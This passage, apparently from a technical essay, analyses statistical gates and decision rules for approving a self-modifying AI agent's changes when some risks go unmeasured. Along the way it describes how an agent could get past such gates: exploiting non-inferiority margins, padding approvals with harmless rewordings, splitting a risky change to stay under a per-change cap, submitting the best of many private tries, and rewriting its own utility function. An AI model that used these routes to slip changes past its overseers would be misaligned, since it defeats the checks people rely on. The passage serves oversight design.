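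Gao and colleagues say they have no way to work out the right β from data. In one setting, the share of approved changes that brought no improvement was 23% with no correction and zero with a β of 0.03. If an agent gets better at exploiting the validation tasks, a β that was large enough in early rounds may become too small, and this would not show in the gate's own scores. Fresh tasks avoid the problem, but they bring back the burden that TRUST was meant to reduce.

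### How small losses add up

A non-inferiority margin can allow a gradual decline, known in drug trials as bio-creep. A trial may show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each trial compares a new drug with the last one to pass, the drugs can get slightly worse each time.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same effect in medical software that changes after regulators have approved it. With a margin of 1 point, 20 approved changes that each lose 1 point lower the score by 20 points in total. A coding agent that began by repairing 70% of bugs would end at 50%, even though every test result was correct. Bio-creep can happen even when the gate measures the right score, whereas the gate in the chain of updates that Moser and colleagues constructed measured the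 wrong one.

Feng and colleagues simulated this with disease-detection software. They measured its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. The margin was 5 points. Each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. A gate that compared each proposal only with the latest approved version allowed sensitivity to fall from 78.8% in the original version to 71.5%, and specificity fell by a similar amount.

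The gate could instead compare every proposal with the original version. This limits how far the software can fall below its starting point, but it doesn't protect later improvements. When proposals improved for a while and then alternately worsened and improved, this gate ended at about 75% on both measures, while gates that compared proposals with more recent versions reached about 80%.

Feng and colleagues recommend comparing each candidate with every version that the gate has approved so far. If all the tests are correct, no approved version can be more than one margin below the best earlier version on any measure. In the first simulation, gates of this kind kept the system within about a point of the original. The extra comparisons do not use up more of the error budget, because the gate makes them in order from the oldest version to the newest and stops at the first failure. The gate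 can approve a bad candidate only if the candidate wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail, which happens with probability at most α.

TRUST compares each candidate only with the incumbent, and its experiments used a margin of 10 points. In principle, three approvals in a row could lower the system's score by almost 30 points without any of them counting as bad. Nothing like this happened in the experiments, where the average fall from a peak was at most 0.27 points in any setting, but those proposals were not designed to exploit the margin.

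Another weakness, which Feng and colleagues point out, is that a developer can inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable replacements for the other. They therefore let a gate earn back error budget only when a new version is clearly better than the previous benchmark. TRUST makes later tests easier after every approval, so an agent that proposed many harmless rewordings could raise the level at which the gate tests its riskier changes. The number of bad approvals could then grow even while their share stayed within the budget.

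Feng and colleagues doubt that a fully automatic gate can both control errors forever and approve good changes quickly. They suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic gate handling the changes in between. An agent that proposes changes every day would presumably need much more frequent reviews.

The earlier error guarantees also hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes. Feng and colleagues simulated what happens when the distribution changes. The proposed versions were worse on average but better at certain times, and the gate approved some of them during those times. Sensitivity ended at 63%, while the original version would have had 77%. A coding agent could face the same problem if a company tests a change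 on one kind of project and then starts a different kind.

### When justified approvals make a reckless policy

A series of approvals can be reckless even if each one looks justified. One participant in *Another take on agent foundations*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, worries that an AI system will make changes to itself that each seem worthwhile, even though a policy of making changes at that level of certainty would probably end in disaster.

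Suppose each change makes a system 2% more valuable but has a 1% chance of destroying it. The expected value after one change is 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098 times the value before it, so an overseer who looks only at expected value will approve it. After 200 such changes, the chance that the system still exists is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The expected value has risen sevenfold, because a system that survives is worth about 52 times as much as at the start.

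The policy looks reckless here because a single failure destroys everything gained so far and ends the series. If each failure caused only a limited loss that added to the others, a series of worthwhile bets would usually be worthwhile as a whole. The policy can also be reckless if the overseer repeats the same mistake, such as estimating the chance of destruction at 0.1% each time when it is really 1%. An error budget helps because it limits the total risk before anyone considers an individual change, but it covers only the risks that the gate measures.

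Another participant in the same discussion is less worried. He thinks most bad changes make a system somewhat worse without making it dangerous, and that a competent system could notice the problem and undo the change. It could also test the change on a copy of itself first. He gives the example of OpenAI Five, which learned to play a video game even though a bug penalised it for reaching level 25. The first participant replies with the example of Eurisko, an early program that could modify its own rules and sometimes damaged itself so badly that its programmer had to restart it.

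The two mainly disagree about whether a change could damage the ability to notice and correct mistakes. Many small errors are tolerable as long as that ability stays intact, but if a change can weaken it, later errors become harder to find and the record of earlier approvals provides little evidence about whether the next change is safe.

### What a certificate covers

A statistical certificate covers only the score that the overseer declared in advance, on the kind of tasks that the test sampled. Wu and colleagues state that the certificate cannot correct for a badly chosen objective, contaminated test data or a changed evaluator. It also covers only what the gate tested. If an agent proposes a new training procedure and the gate tests one model from that procedure, the certificate doesn't extend to the next model, which may be worse.

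The certificate also concerns an average, so it does not limit rare, severe losses. Suppose a candidate repairs 5% more bugs but deletes a customer's database once in 100,000 jobs. If the score is 1 for a successful repair and 0 for anything else, deleting a database scores the same as a repair that fails harmlessly. The candidate is a real improvement by that score, and a well-designed gate should approve it. An overseer who could measure such damage reliably could add it to the score with a suitable penalty, but an unchecked dimension has no measurement to add.

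## What a measured gain says about an unmeasured dimension

An overseer can sometimes infer a modification's unmeasured effects from its measured ones. If a coding agent repairs more bugs because it understands the code better, it will probably leave fewer security holes too. But the same gain suggests it may leave more of them if it came from skipping slow security checks. The gain may also have nothing to do with security, in which case it is no evidence about security.

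### A simple model of hidden effects

Suppose that an agent's proposals differ in both their measured gain b and their hidden effect u, and that both average zero. Suppose also that b and u are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of the two. Write σb and σu for their standard deviations and ρ for their correlation. The hidden effect then splits into two parts:

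u = kb + r, where k = ρσu/σb

With this choice of k, the remainder r has no correlation with b. For jointly normal quantities this makes r independent of b, so r averages zero whatever the measured gain. The average total effect of changes with measured gain b, written E[b + u | b], is therefore

E[b + u | b] = b + kb = b(1 + ρσu/σb)

If ρ is −0.6 and hidden effects vary twice as much as measured ones (σu = 2σb), then k is −1.2. Each unit of measured gain predicts a hidden loss of 1.2 units and so a net loss of 0.2, which means that a larger measured gain predicts a larger net loss. If the compressed memory from the earlier example came from such an agent, its measured gain of 8 units would predict a hidden loss of 9.6 and a net loss of 1.6.

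A measured gain predicts a net loss only if ρ is below −σb/σu, which is −0.5 here. If hidden effects vary less than measured ones, even a perfect negative correlation can't make the expected net effect of a measured gain negative. The overseer therefore needs a rough idea of how large hidden effects can be, as well as whether they tend to move with or against measured ones.

The prediction is also only an average. In this example, r has a standard deviation of 1.6σb. If σb is 4 units, a change with a measured gain of 8 still has about a 40% chance of being a net improvement.

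An overseer could estimate ρ by thoroughly auditing some past changes. If 30 audits gave a correlation of −0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.79 to −0.31, and the break-even value of −0.5 would be well inside it. If the company audited only changes that it had approved for their high scores, the correlation would look weaker than it is among all proposals. That selection would not change the slope k in this model, so k is the better quantity to estimate.

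The model assumes that hidden effects average zero. If an agent's changes instead reduce hidden value by an average of 3 units, whatever the measured gain, the expected result of any change with a measured gain below 3 units is a net loss.

Bell curves also describe rare, severe faults poorly. In the compressed-memory case, a 3% chance of a hidden fault gave an expected loss of 6 units against a gain of 8. That 3% should rise if faulty memories are more likely than sound ones to produce large gains, perhaps because skipping security checks makes repairs pass sooner. If a gain of this size is twice as likely from a faulty memory, the chance of a fault rises to 5.8% and the expected loss to nearly 12 units. If it is only 1.35 times as likely, the expected loss already cancels the gain.

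### When the gain is partly luck

So far b has been the true gain on the checked dimensions, but an overseer sees only an estimate of it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect its true value to be lower than that estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. The option with the highest estimate is usually good, but its estimate is usually also too high.

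In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise. On average, the option with the highest estimate looks 0.85 standard deviations of the noise better than it is. The same calculation for 20 equal options gives about 1.87 standard deviations.

With 200 test repairs and a true success rate of 62%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points. The best of 20 candidates that are no better than the incumbent would appear to have gained about 6.4 points, which is most of the compressed memory's 8-point gain. An overseer may not know about the other 19 candidates, because an agent can try 20 versions by itself and submit only the best one.

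The bias shrinks when the options really differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options that lie one noise standard deviation apart. They attribute the mistake to an error in their simulation.

Testing the winner again on fresh tasks removes this bias, as the statistical gates described earlier do. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes another remedy, a hierarchical Bayesian analysis that it credits to Smith and Winkler. The analysis treats the true gains as draws from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards that distribution's average. If true gains average zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.4 points, the overseer should multiply each estimate by 3²/(3² + 3.4²), or about 0.44.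 An apparent gain of 8 points becomes about 3.5. If the assumed distribution is right, the overseer can make this correction without knowing how many versions the agent tried.

Neither remedy deals with a negative correlation between b and u. Suppose the overseer can measure b perfectly, and ρ is again −0.6 with σu = 2σb. Choosing a candidate at random gives an average total effect of zero. Choosing the one with the largest measured gain gives an average of −0.37σb with 20 candidates and −0.65σb with 1,000. Searching more candidates therefore makes the average result worse. This is one motive for quantilizers, covered in the next sections, which choose at random among good options instead of taking the best.

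### When measured gains use up hidden value

There is also reason to expect a negative correlation in some settings. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system whose owner wants more of each of the world's L attributes. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all increase forever. The system's score depends on fewer than L attributes, and the system keeps changing the world to raise that score.

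If this process settles, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could still raise its score by lowering that attribute and using the freed resources to raise a scored one.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, but their score includes only revenue and engagement quality. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The numbers below are one possible path under that limit, with no attribute allowed below zero:

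| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the score is a useful guide, because the site gives up a little diversity and well-being for a lot of revenue and engagement. Later, the same trade becomes harmful. An overseer who checked only the early changes would correctly conclude that gains in the score had been good for the site, and could then approve later, harmful changes because of that record.

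Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the eventual loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. A large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, when each attribute has steeply diminishing returns and its costs and benefits don't depend on the other attributes.

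Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that these conditions miss the important cases in both directions. A lower limit on the attribute missing from the score can prevent a loss. In one of his examples, two attributes start at 2 each, and maximizing only one raises the total from 4 to about 4.25. But if both start at 3, the same process lowers the total from 6 to about 4.25. The conditions also exclude any situation with a limit on how bad things can get, although maximizing an incomplete score can clearly do harm there too.

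Neth proposes a simpler condition, which is that some attribute missing from the score is above its minimum now, and every possible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. If this holds, maximizing the score must eventually leave the owner worse off than at the start. This condition is easier to apply to a coding agent, since a company can often say that an agent with no regard for security would be worse than its current one, however many bugs it fixed. But like the original theorem, Neth's result concerns the long run and does not estimate how many changes it takes.

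Three assumptions matter when applying the model to self-modification:

- The attributes must compete for something. An agent with a fixed time limit per job may repair more bugs by spending less time on security. A change that makes the agent better at reading code can improve both, and the model, with its fixed resource limit, has no place for such a change.
- The changes must be able to affect the missing attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system holds these fixed, a suitably built score rises only when true value rises.
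- The score must stay the same. If the owner keeps revising it to cover whichever attributes currently matter most, and the system moves slowly, small steps can be safe.

That last result holds only if the system never gives up hidden value without getting something measured in return. An ordinary bug can violate this condition by damaging something hidden for no benefit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that without the condition, the policy with the best worst case is to switch the system off immediately. Neth adds that the owner can revise the score correctly only by measuring the missing attributes and how much they matter. An overseer with an unchecked dimension does not have those measurements.

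A score can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a score that gives a little credit for an intermediate step toward a goal. In its example, an agent earns more on average by staying at the intermediate step forever than by completing the goal. Similarly, a coding agent that earned credit for writing tests might write tests indefinitely and repair little code.

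Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) contains a related result about paying employees. An employee divides their effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. For a fixed wage, the employee will willingly do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how it is divided, so they can divide it as the employer prefers. If the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, every hour spent on the unmeasured task costs the employee part of the bonus, so a self-interested employee stops doing the unmeasured task. If that task is essential, the employer does best by paying no bonus, even when the other task is easy to measure.

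The result assumes that the tasks compete for effort. If work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, a bonus for the measured task can increase effort on both. An employee who cares about the unmeasured task for its own sake may also keep doing it.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing AI systems to writing contracts, since both require turning goals into rules that capture them imperfectly. The comparison holds even if an AI agent does not dislike effort, because a time limit can also make tasks compete. Approval works like a bonus when it affects what the agent proposes next, as it does when each approved version writes the next proposal.

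An overseer can use these results without estimating ρ by asking how the candidate achieved its gain. If the agent repairs more bugs in the same time, the overseer can ask what it has stopped doing. A reviewer could answer that for a plain-text instruction, but probably not for the compressed memory.

### Testing for damage elsewhere

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a change that fixes one problem damages something else. When the agent in this study fails at a task, it writes itself a new rule, such as an instruction for future tasks. A gate outside the agent's control then accepts or rejects the rule.

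Where possible, the gate replays recorded sessions with the new rule in force. It uses up to three sessions containing the failure that prompted the rule and up to two *protected cases*, which are sessions containing behaviour that previously scored well. Scores run from 0 to 1. The gate applies a veto rule, keeping the new rule if the relevant score rises by at least 0.05 in one of the failure cases and no measured score falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

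Across 16 runs on three families of benchmark tasks, replay led the gate to reject 383 rules. Of these, 211 (55%) had improved the failure that prompted them but damaged protected behaviour. A gate that tested only the original failure would have approved all 211.

The 55% is a share of rejected rules, not of all rules that fixed the original failure. Including the roughly 420 rules that the gate approved after replay, about 630 rules fixed the original failure, and the gate detected damage from about a third of them. To tell whether gains predict damage, one would also need to know how often rules that fixed nothing caused damage, and the published counts do not separate those cases.

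Tayebati and colleagues emphasise that the gate can detect only a small part of the possible damage. It checks at most two protected cases per round, without selecting them for relevance to the new rule. If a rule harmed 5% of past sessions, a check of two random sessions would miss the harm about 90% of the time. Some benchmarks had even weaker checks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the gate could not replay sessions. Instead, it checked whether the original failure returned in the next three sessions. It used no protected cases there and rejected nothing.

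The count could also be too high. The agents behave differently from run to run, and Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often repeating a replay would give the same verdict. If the gate made eight independent comparisons on protected behaviour, and each had a 5% chance of showing a drop by luck, a third of harmless rules would appear to cause damage. Some of the drops were much larger than the margin, including one of 0.60 in task completion, but separating real damage from noise would require repeated replays.

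The agents with the gate had higher average task scores than the unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, though only two of the differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues did not test an agent that kept every rule it wrote, so these comparisons cannot show how much the gate itself helped.

In one run, rules that had each passed the gate seem to have done harm in combination. The agent's advantage over the unmodified version fell from 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last, while the number of active rules rose from 13 to 70. The rules may have conflicted with each other, or the growing collection may have distracted the agent. A gate that tests one rule at a time can miss both problems.

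### Suspiciously large gains

In the normal model, if moderate gains predict a net improvement, larger gains predict a larger one. This prediction can fail when some candidates exploit a flaw in the scoring. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can rewrite its own prompts, tools and memory. Its gate accepts a change only if neither of two sets of tasks shows a score drop of more than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the cost is at most 1.5 times the incumbent's. The gate holds changes with unusually large gains, those above 0.3, for a human to review.

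A calculation shows why this might be sensible. Suppose 2% of changes exploit the scoring and half of those gain more than 0.3, while only one in 500 honest changes gains that much. Then about 84% of the changes that gain more than 0.3 exploit the scoring.

The rule misses exploits that produce modest gains. It also stops working once the incumbent scores above 0.7, since no candidate can then gain more than 0.3. A threshold relative to the remaining room for improvement would avoid the second problem.

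Ganesan gives some evidence that the underlying problem is real. Agents exploited lenient scoring four times, usually within a single round, but this happened when the system was searching for solutions to research problems, not changing itself. In the one reported attempt to adopt a playbook that the system had written for itself, the gate rejected the playbook because of its cost. There is therefore little evidence yet about how well the large-gain rule works for self-modifications.

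### Forecasts made by the system itself

An overseer could also ask the system to predict the hidden effects of its own change. How useful the answer is depends partly on the standard the system uses. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of ideal agent that can change their own behaviour or utility function.

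A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have at the time, so it does best by adopting a function that gives every outcome the highest score. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. It then succeeds completely by its new standard and has no reason to win at chess.

An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its current utility function but assumes that modifying itself will not change its behaviour. It is therefore indifferent between a harmless modification and a ruinous one.

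A *realistic* agent predicts how its modified version would behave and judges that behavior by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out choosing perfectly, all its later versions will too, as judged by the original utility function. The chess agent would reject the change because its successor would play worse.

A forecast of benefit should therefore judge the candidate's predicted behaviour by the standard in force before the change. A company that let a candidate grade its own repairs would repeat the hedonistic agent's mistake.

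Under the theorem, the agent preserves its original utility function, including any errors in it. If the function omits security, the agent will preserve that omission. Everitt and colleagues also note that such an agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct the function.

Real systems do not choose perfectly, and *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that small imperfections can have large effects. The paper's agent values the next step's rewards at γ times the present step's, with γ slightly below 1. At the start, its choices are worth at most ε less in total than the best possible ones, as judged from that moment.

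A loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ from the viewpoint of the first step. The agent can therefore stay within its initial error of ε while accepting a later loss as large as

δ = ε/γ^(t−1)

up to the maximum value available, 1/(1 − γ), when each step is worth between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, that maximum is 100. An initial error of 1 allows a loss of about 2.7 after 100 steps and the full 100 after about 460. The agent might, for instance, adopt a change that does no harm for a year and then ruins its work, because it gives almost no weight to what happens so late.

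This is a worst case and doesn't show that real agents deteriorate at that rate. In the model, the agent can also make any change at any time, and humans have no chance to correct it. Still, an overseer who cares about the distant future shouldn't rely on forecasts from a system that heavily discounts it.

Tětek and colleagues find that errors in knowledge are less dangerous. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 2 out of 100 at γ = 0.99, no matter how many times it modifies itself. This bound holds only if the error is small in every situation, and a utility function that omits a whole dimension can be badly wrong in the situations where that dimension matters.

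Forecasts also suffer from the optimizer's curse. An agent that proposes the change with the best forecast out of many will tend to pick one it has overestimated. Overseers can correct for this by comparing past forecasts with results. The Infinity Machine does this for the fixes its agent predicts, and gives less work to an agent whose predictions keep failing. But this record covers only effects that the tests measured. An agent could predict test scores accurately for months while being wrong about security, and only an audit of the unmeasured effects would reveal the error.

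## Rules for weighing benefit against an unchecked risk

Audits, forecasts and measured gains can narrow down the chance of a hidden fault, but eventually the reviewers must decide with the evidence they have. For the compressed memory, they are weighing a gain of 8 units a quarter against a possible loss of 200, whose probability p they put between 1% and 10%, with a best guess of 3%. If rejection counts as 0, the average value of approval over one quarter is

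V(p) = 8 − 200p

This is 6 units at 1%, 2 at 3% and −12 at 10%. It is zero at 4%, so the decision would be easy if the whole range lay on one side of 4%. Since the range includes 4%, reviewers with the same evidence can reach different decisions under different rules:

| Rule | How the reviewers decide | Result for the compressed memory |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Approve if the average result at the best guess is above zero | 8 − 6 = 2, so approve |
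| Maximin | Approve if the worst average result in the range is above zero | 8 − 20 = −12, so reject |
| Hurwicz's rule | Approve if a weighted average of the best and worst results is above zero | Approve only if the best result gets more than two thirds of the weight |
| Probability cap of 5% | Reject if the fault is more likely than 5% | Passes on the best guess, fails on the upper bound |
| Veto on ignorance | Refuse until someone has checked the dimension | Refuse |
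| Lexical rule | Compare security first, and repairs only if security is equal | Reject |

### Expected value

Under the expected-value rule, the reviewers weight each possible result by its probability and approve if the total is above zero. For a gain b and a loss L that has probability p, they approve if b > pL, or equivalently if p < b/L. A large enough benefit can offset any risk. If the new memory's benefit were 16 units instead of 8, the reviewers would accept any fault probability below 8%.

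Marschak (1951), in *Why "Should" Statisticians and Businessmen Maximize "Moral Expectation"?*, treats the "should" as practical, as in "Why should a builder act on a certain assumption?" "Moral expectation" is an old name for expected utility, the average value of the results to the person choosing. One practical argument for maximizing it is that this works well over many decisions. If the company approves 100 changes like this one and 3% are faulty, it gains 800 units a quarter, loses 600 and ends up 200 ahead.

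That argument holds only if the estimated probability of a fault is accurate. If 5% of the changes are faulty, the company loses 1,000 units and ends up 200 behind. The losses must also add up, which they did not in the earlier example, where one failure destroyed the whole system.

The obvious objection is that the reviewers have no good way to arrive at 3%. A defender of expected value can reply that they can't avoid estimating the probability. If they care only about average results, approving the memory commits them to a probability below 4%, and rejecting it to one above 4%. It seems better to state the number and let others criticise it.

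The calculation may also leave out losses that nobody has thought of. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, show that an agent can be cautious and still maximise expected value if it allows for such losses. The true rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers it possible that some action leads to a very large negative reward, −L. After a long run of high rewards, a novel scheme that might lead to −L looks like a bad bet to the agent. If the agent's predicted value falls below a fixed threshold, a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average shortfall against its best mentor shrinks towards zero, and that the agent's own optimising never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused one.

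The reviewers could similarly add a 0.5% chance of an unforeseen loss of 1,000 units. This would lower the expected value from 2 to −3, and they would reject the memory. However, they would have made up both the probability and the size of the loss, and a 0.1% chance would have left the expected value at 1.

### Maximin and ambiguity

People do not always choose as if they had a single probability in mind. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment that Ellsberg published in 1961. Two urns each hold 100 black and red balls, with 50 of each colour in urn A and an unknown proportion in urn B. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. Experimenters have found that people are indifferent between the colours but prefer betting on urn A to betting on urn B.

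No probability fits these choices. Someone who prefers betting on black from urn A must think that urn B has less than a 50% chance of giving black. If they also prefer betting on red from urn A, they must think that urn B has less than a 50% chance of giving red, but the two chances have to add up to 100%. This weakens the reply that every decision reveals a probability. Even if one decision about the memory fits a probability above or below 4%, there may be no probability that fits a pattern of decisions.

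Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that such a person has too little information to settle on one probability for urn B, and so considers a set of probabilities. The person values each option by its lowest expected utility across that set, and picks the option for which this is highest:

value of f = the minimum, over all probabilities P in the set C, of the expected utility of f under P

If the set for urn B runs from 40 to 60 black balls, and utility equals money, either bet on urn B is worth $40, while a bet on urn A is worth $50.

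They derive this rule from conditions on a person's preferences. Three are standard: the person can rank all the options consistently, very small changes in probability do not reverse a strict preference, and an option that is at least as good in every situation is at least as good overall. Two more do most of the work:

- Certainty-independence means that if the person prefers f to g, mixing each of them in the same proportion with the same sure result doesn't change the preference.
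- Uncertainty aversion means that if f and g are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on black or red from urn B has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences meet all five conditions exactly when the rule above, with some utility function and some set C, reproduces those preferences. They link this result to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote in 1950 that a minimax solution, which makes the worst expected loss as small as possible, is generally reasonable when the experimenter does not know the prior probabilities.

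C comes from the person's preferences, so the theorem doesn't determine which probabilities the reviewers should include in it. C may contain only one probability, in which case maximin is the same as expected value. Someone who accepts all five conditions could therefore approve the compressed memory.

The decision depends entirely on the upper end of the range for p. If it is 3.9%, the worst case is a gain of 0.2 units and the reviewers approve; if it is 4.1%, the worst case is a loss of 0.2 and they reject. A reviewer who wants a particular answer can get it by adjusting this number, which has the least evidence behind it. If the reviewers admit complete ignorance and allow p to be as high as 100%, the worst case is a loss of 192, and they would reject any change whose gain is smaller than the worst loss they can imagine.

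The remedy is to base the range on evidence. If the company had audited 74 similar changes and found no fault, the 95% upper bound on p would be just below 4%, and maximin would approve. But nobody can read the compressed memory, so the audits would have to track the behavior of agents with such memories over a long period. The company would also have to argue that the new memory is similar enough to those 74 for the bound to apply.

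### Hurwicz's rule and regret

Under maximin, two changes with the same worst case are equally good even if one of them could bring a hundred times the benefit. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise around 1951. The reviewers choose a weight a for the best case and give the rest to the worst. For the compressed memory, they approve if

6a − 12(1 − a) > 0, which means a > 2/3

With equal weights the result is −3, and the overseers reject the modification. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), a philosophy blog post, notes that the weights could also vary with the best and worst values.

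Arrow and Hurwicz (2011), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, give a reason to consider only the best and worst results. Suppose the reviewers know nothing about which of two situations, "fault" and "no fault", is more likely. They could split "fault" into ten equally harmful kinds. Since they know nothing about the chances of any of them, the longer list should not change their decision. Averaging over the list would change it, so under complete ignorance only the best and worst results can matter.

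The reviewers of the memory are not completely ignorant, though, because they have a best guess of 3%, which Hurwicz's rule does not use. The result also depends on what they count as a case. If the cases are the two possible outcomes, instead of the averages at 1% and 10%, the best is 8 and the worst is −192. The reviewers would then approve the memory only if they gave the best case more than 96% of the weight. They could not learn the right weight from any evidence about the memory.

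Gilboa and Schmeidler distinguish maximin from minimax regret, which Savage proposed. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available in the same situation. The reviewers' regret is 12 units if they approve the memory and p is 10%, and 6 units if they reject it and p is 1%. Rejecting therefore minimizes their largest possible regret.

Unlike maximin, minimax regret counts the benefit lost by rejecting a good change. Suppose the range were 1% to 6%. The worst case of approval would be −4, so maximin would still reject. But the largest regret would be 4 from approving and 6 from rejecting, so minimax regret would approve. The decision still depends on the range, but on both ends rather than only the upper one.

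### Caps on the probability of a fault

Expected value and maximin both need a figure for the loss, and reviewers may be unable to agree on one if the fault could expose customers' passwords or injure somebody. A probability cap doesn't need that figure, because reviewers refuse any change whose chance of a serious fault is above a fixed limit, whatever its benefit.

A cap of 5% allows the memory if it applies to the best guess and blocks it if it applies to the upper bound. If the company doesn't specify which, the cap doesn't settle whether to approve the memory. Applying the cap to the upper bound rewards better evidence, because more audits can lower the bound. If the cap applies to the best guess, a 3% estimate from a thousand audits counts the same as a 3% estimate from a hunch.

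A change that passes the cap may still not be worth approving. For example, a change that gains 1 unit and has a 3% chance of the same fault would pass a 5% cap but lose 5 units on average. The reviewers therefore need another rule for changes that pass. ALARP, a principle from safety regulation covered in a later section, has such a rule.

Bengio and colleagues propose one way to obtain the estimate. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes it as an AI system with no goals of its own that would model the world, estimate the probability that an action breaks a safety specification, and allow or block high-stakes actions. Separating the estimate from the agent proposing the change removes one source of bias. But the company would still need to check that faults occur about 3% of the time when the system predicts 3%, which requires auditing many changes. The estimate also covers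 only the harms in the specification.

Critics can ask why the limit should be 5% and not 4% or 6%. An overseer can partly answer by deriving the limit from an error budget, which is the chance of at least one fault that the company will accept in a year. If the company approves 20 changes a year, each with an independent 5% chance of a fault, the chance of at least one fault is 64%. To keep that chance to 5%, the company would have to cap the risk of each change at about 0.26%. Somebody still has to choose the yearly figure, but a manager can more easily judge whether a fault in one year out of twenty is acceptable than judge a limit on a single change.

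A shared risk budget also keeps an agent from evading a per-change cap by splitting up a change. Under a cap of 5%, an agent could split a change with a 5.9% chance of a fault into two changes with a 3% chance each, and both would pass. With a shared budget, both would count against the same allowance.

### Vetoes on known harm and on ignorance

A veto on known harm blocks a change if tests show that it damages something protected, while a veto on ignorance blocks a change if nobody has reliable tests for something important. A veto on known harm would allow the compressed memory, since no test has found a fault, but a veto on ignorance would block it.

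The gate that Tayebati and colleagues built rejects modifications known to cause harm. On the benchmark where it could not replay past sessions, a missing test in effect counted as a pass.

Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, take the opposite approach. They work at Uniphore, whose platform automatically improves its deployed agents. A change may go live without a human only if the platform has kept the old version and has measured how well its automated verifier agrees with a trusted reference. Meeting one condition, even with a strong verifier, does not make up for missing the other. The platform can admit a change, reject it as worse, or leave the decision open if a condition is unmet. It records which condition is missing so that a human can see what is needed.

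Wang and Qi measure agreement on a scale from −1 to 1, on which a verifier that always gives the same answer scores 0. They argue for measuring it because of a failure in their own platform. A language model judged whether a set of training data was diverse, with instructions to lower the score if a few sources dominated. In the deployed setting it returned 0.25 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data were, and nothing signalled an error. It returned the same score after they deleted every mention of balance from the instructions. They recommend this deletion as an easy routine test, because a verifier that gives the same score with a criterion removed is not measuring that criterion.

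The evidence that weak verifiers lead to worse changes is thinner. Wang and Qi simulated weaker verifiers by flipping correct verdicts at random. The average loss from choosing a worse change rose from zero to 0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the trend could easily have been chance. They had 20 test tasks and estimate that they would need about 220 to tell. The candidates were also so similar that even choosing at random lost little. Their experiments therefore support measuring verifiers but do not show how strong a verifier has to be. Wang and Qi say the right minimum depends on the platform and moved by as much as 0.15 in either direction with the number of simulations the gate averaged.

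A rule that vetoes any change with unmeasured effects could block nearly everything, because every change has some. Wang and Qi avoid this by applying the veto only to the outcomes that their reference covers. In their airline experiments, the reference covered little except whether the customer database ended in the right state, so a new instruction could pass without anyone having measured its effect on security. Other overseers could likewise draw up a short list of dimensions that must have a working check, though the veto would then protect only those dimensions. For a coding agent, the list might include security settings, access to passwords and the ability to restore the old version.

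Another rule is to refer the change to a human. Wang and Qi's platform requires human approval for changes to a model's weights, partly because the automated judge may be unreliable. But the human may know no more than the judge about the change's unmeasured effects, and will then need one of the other rules to decide.

### Lexical rules

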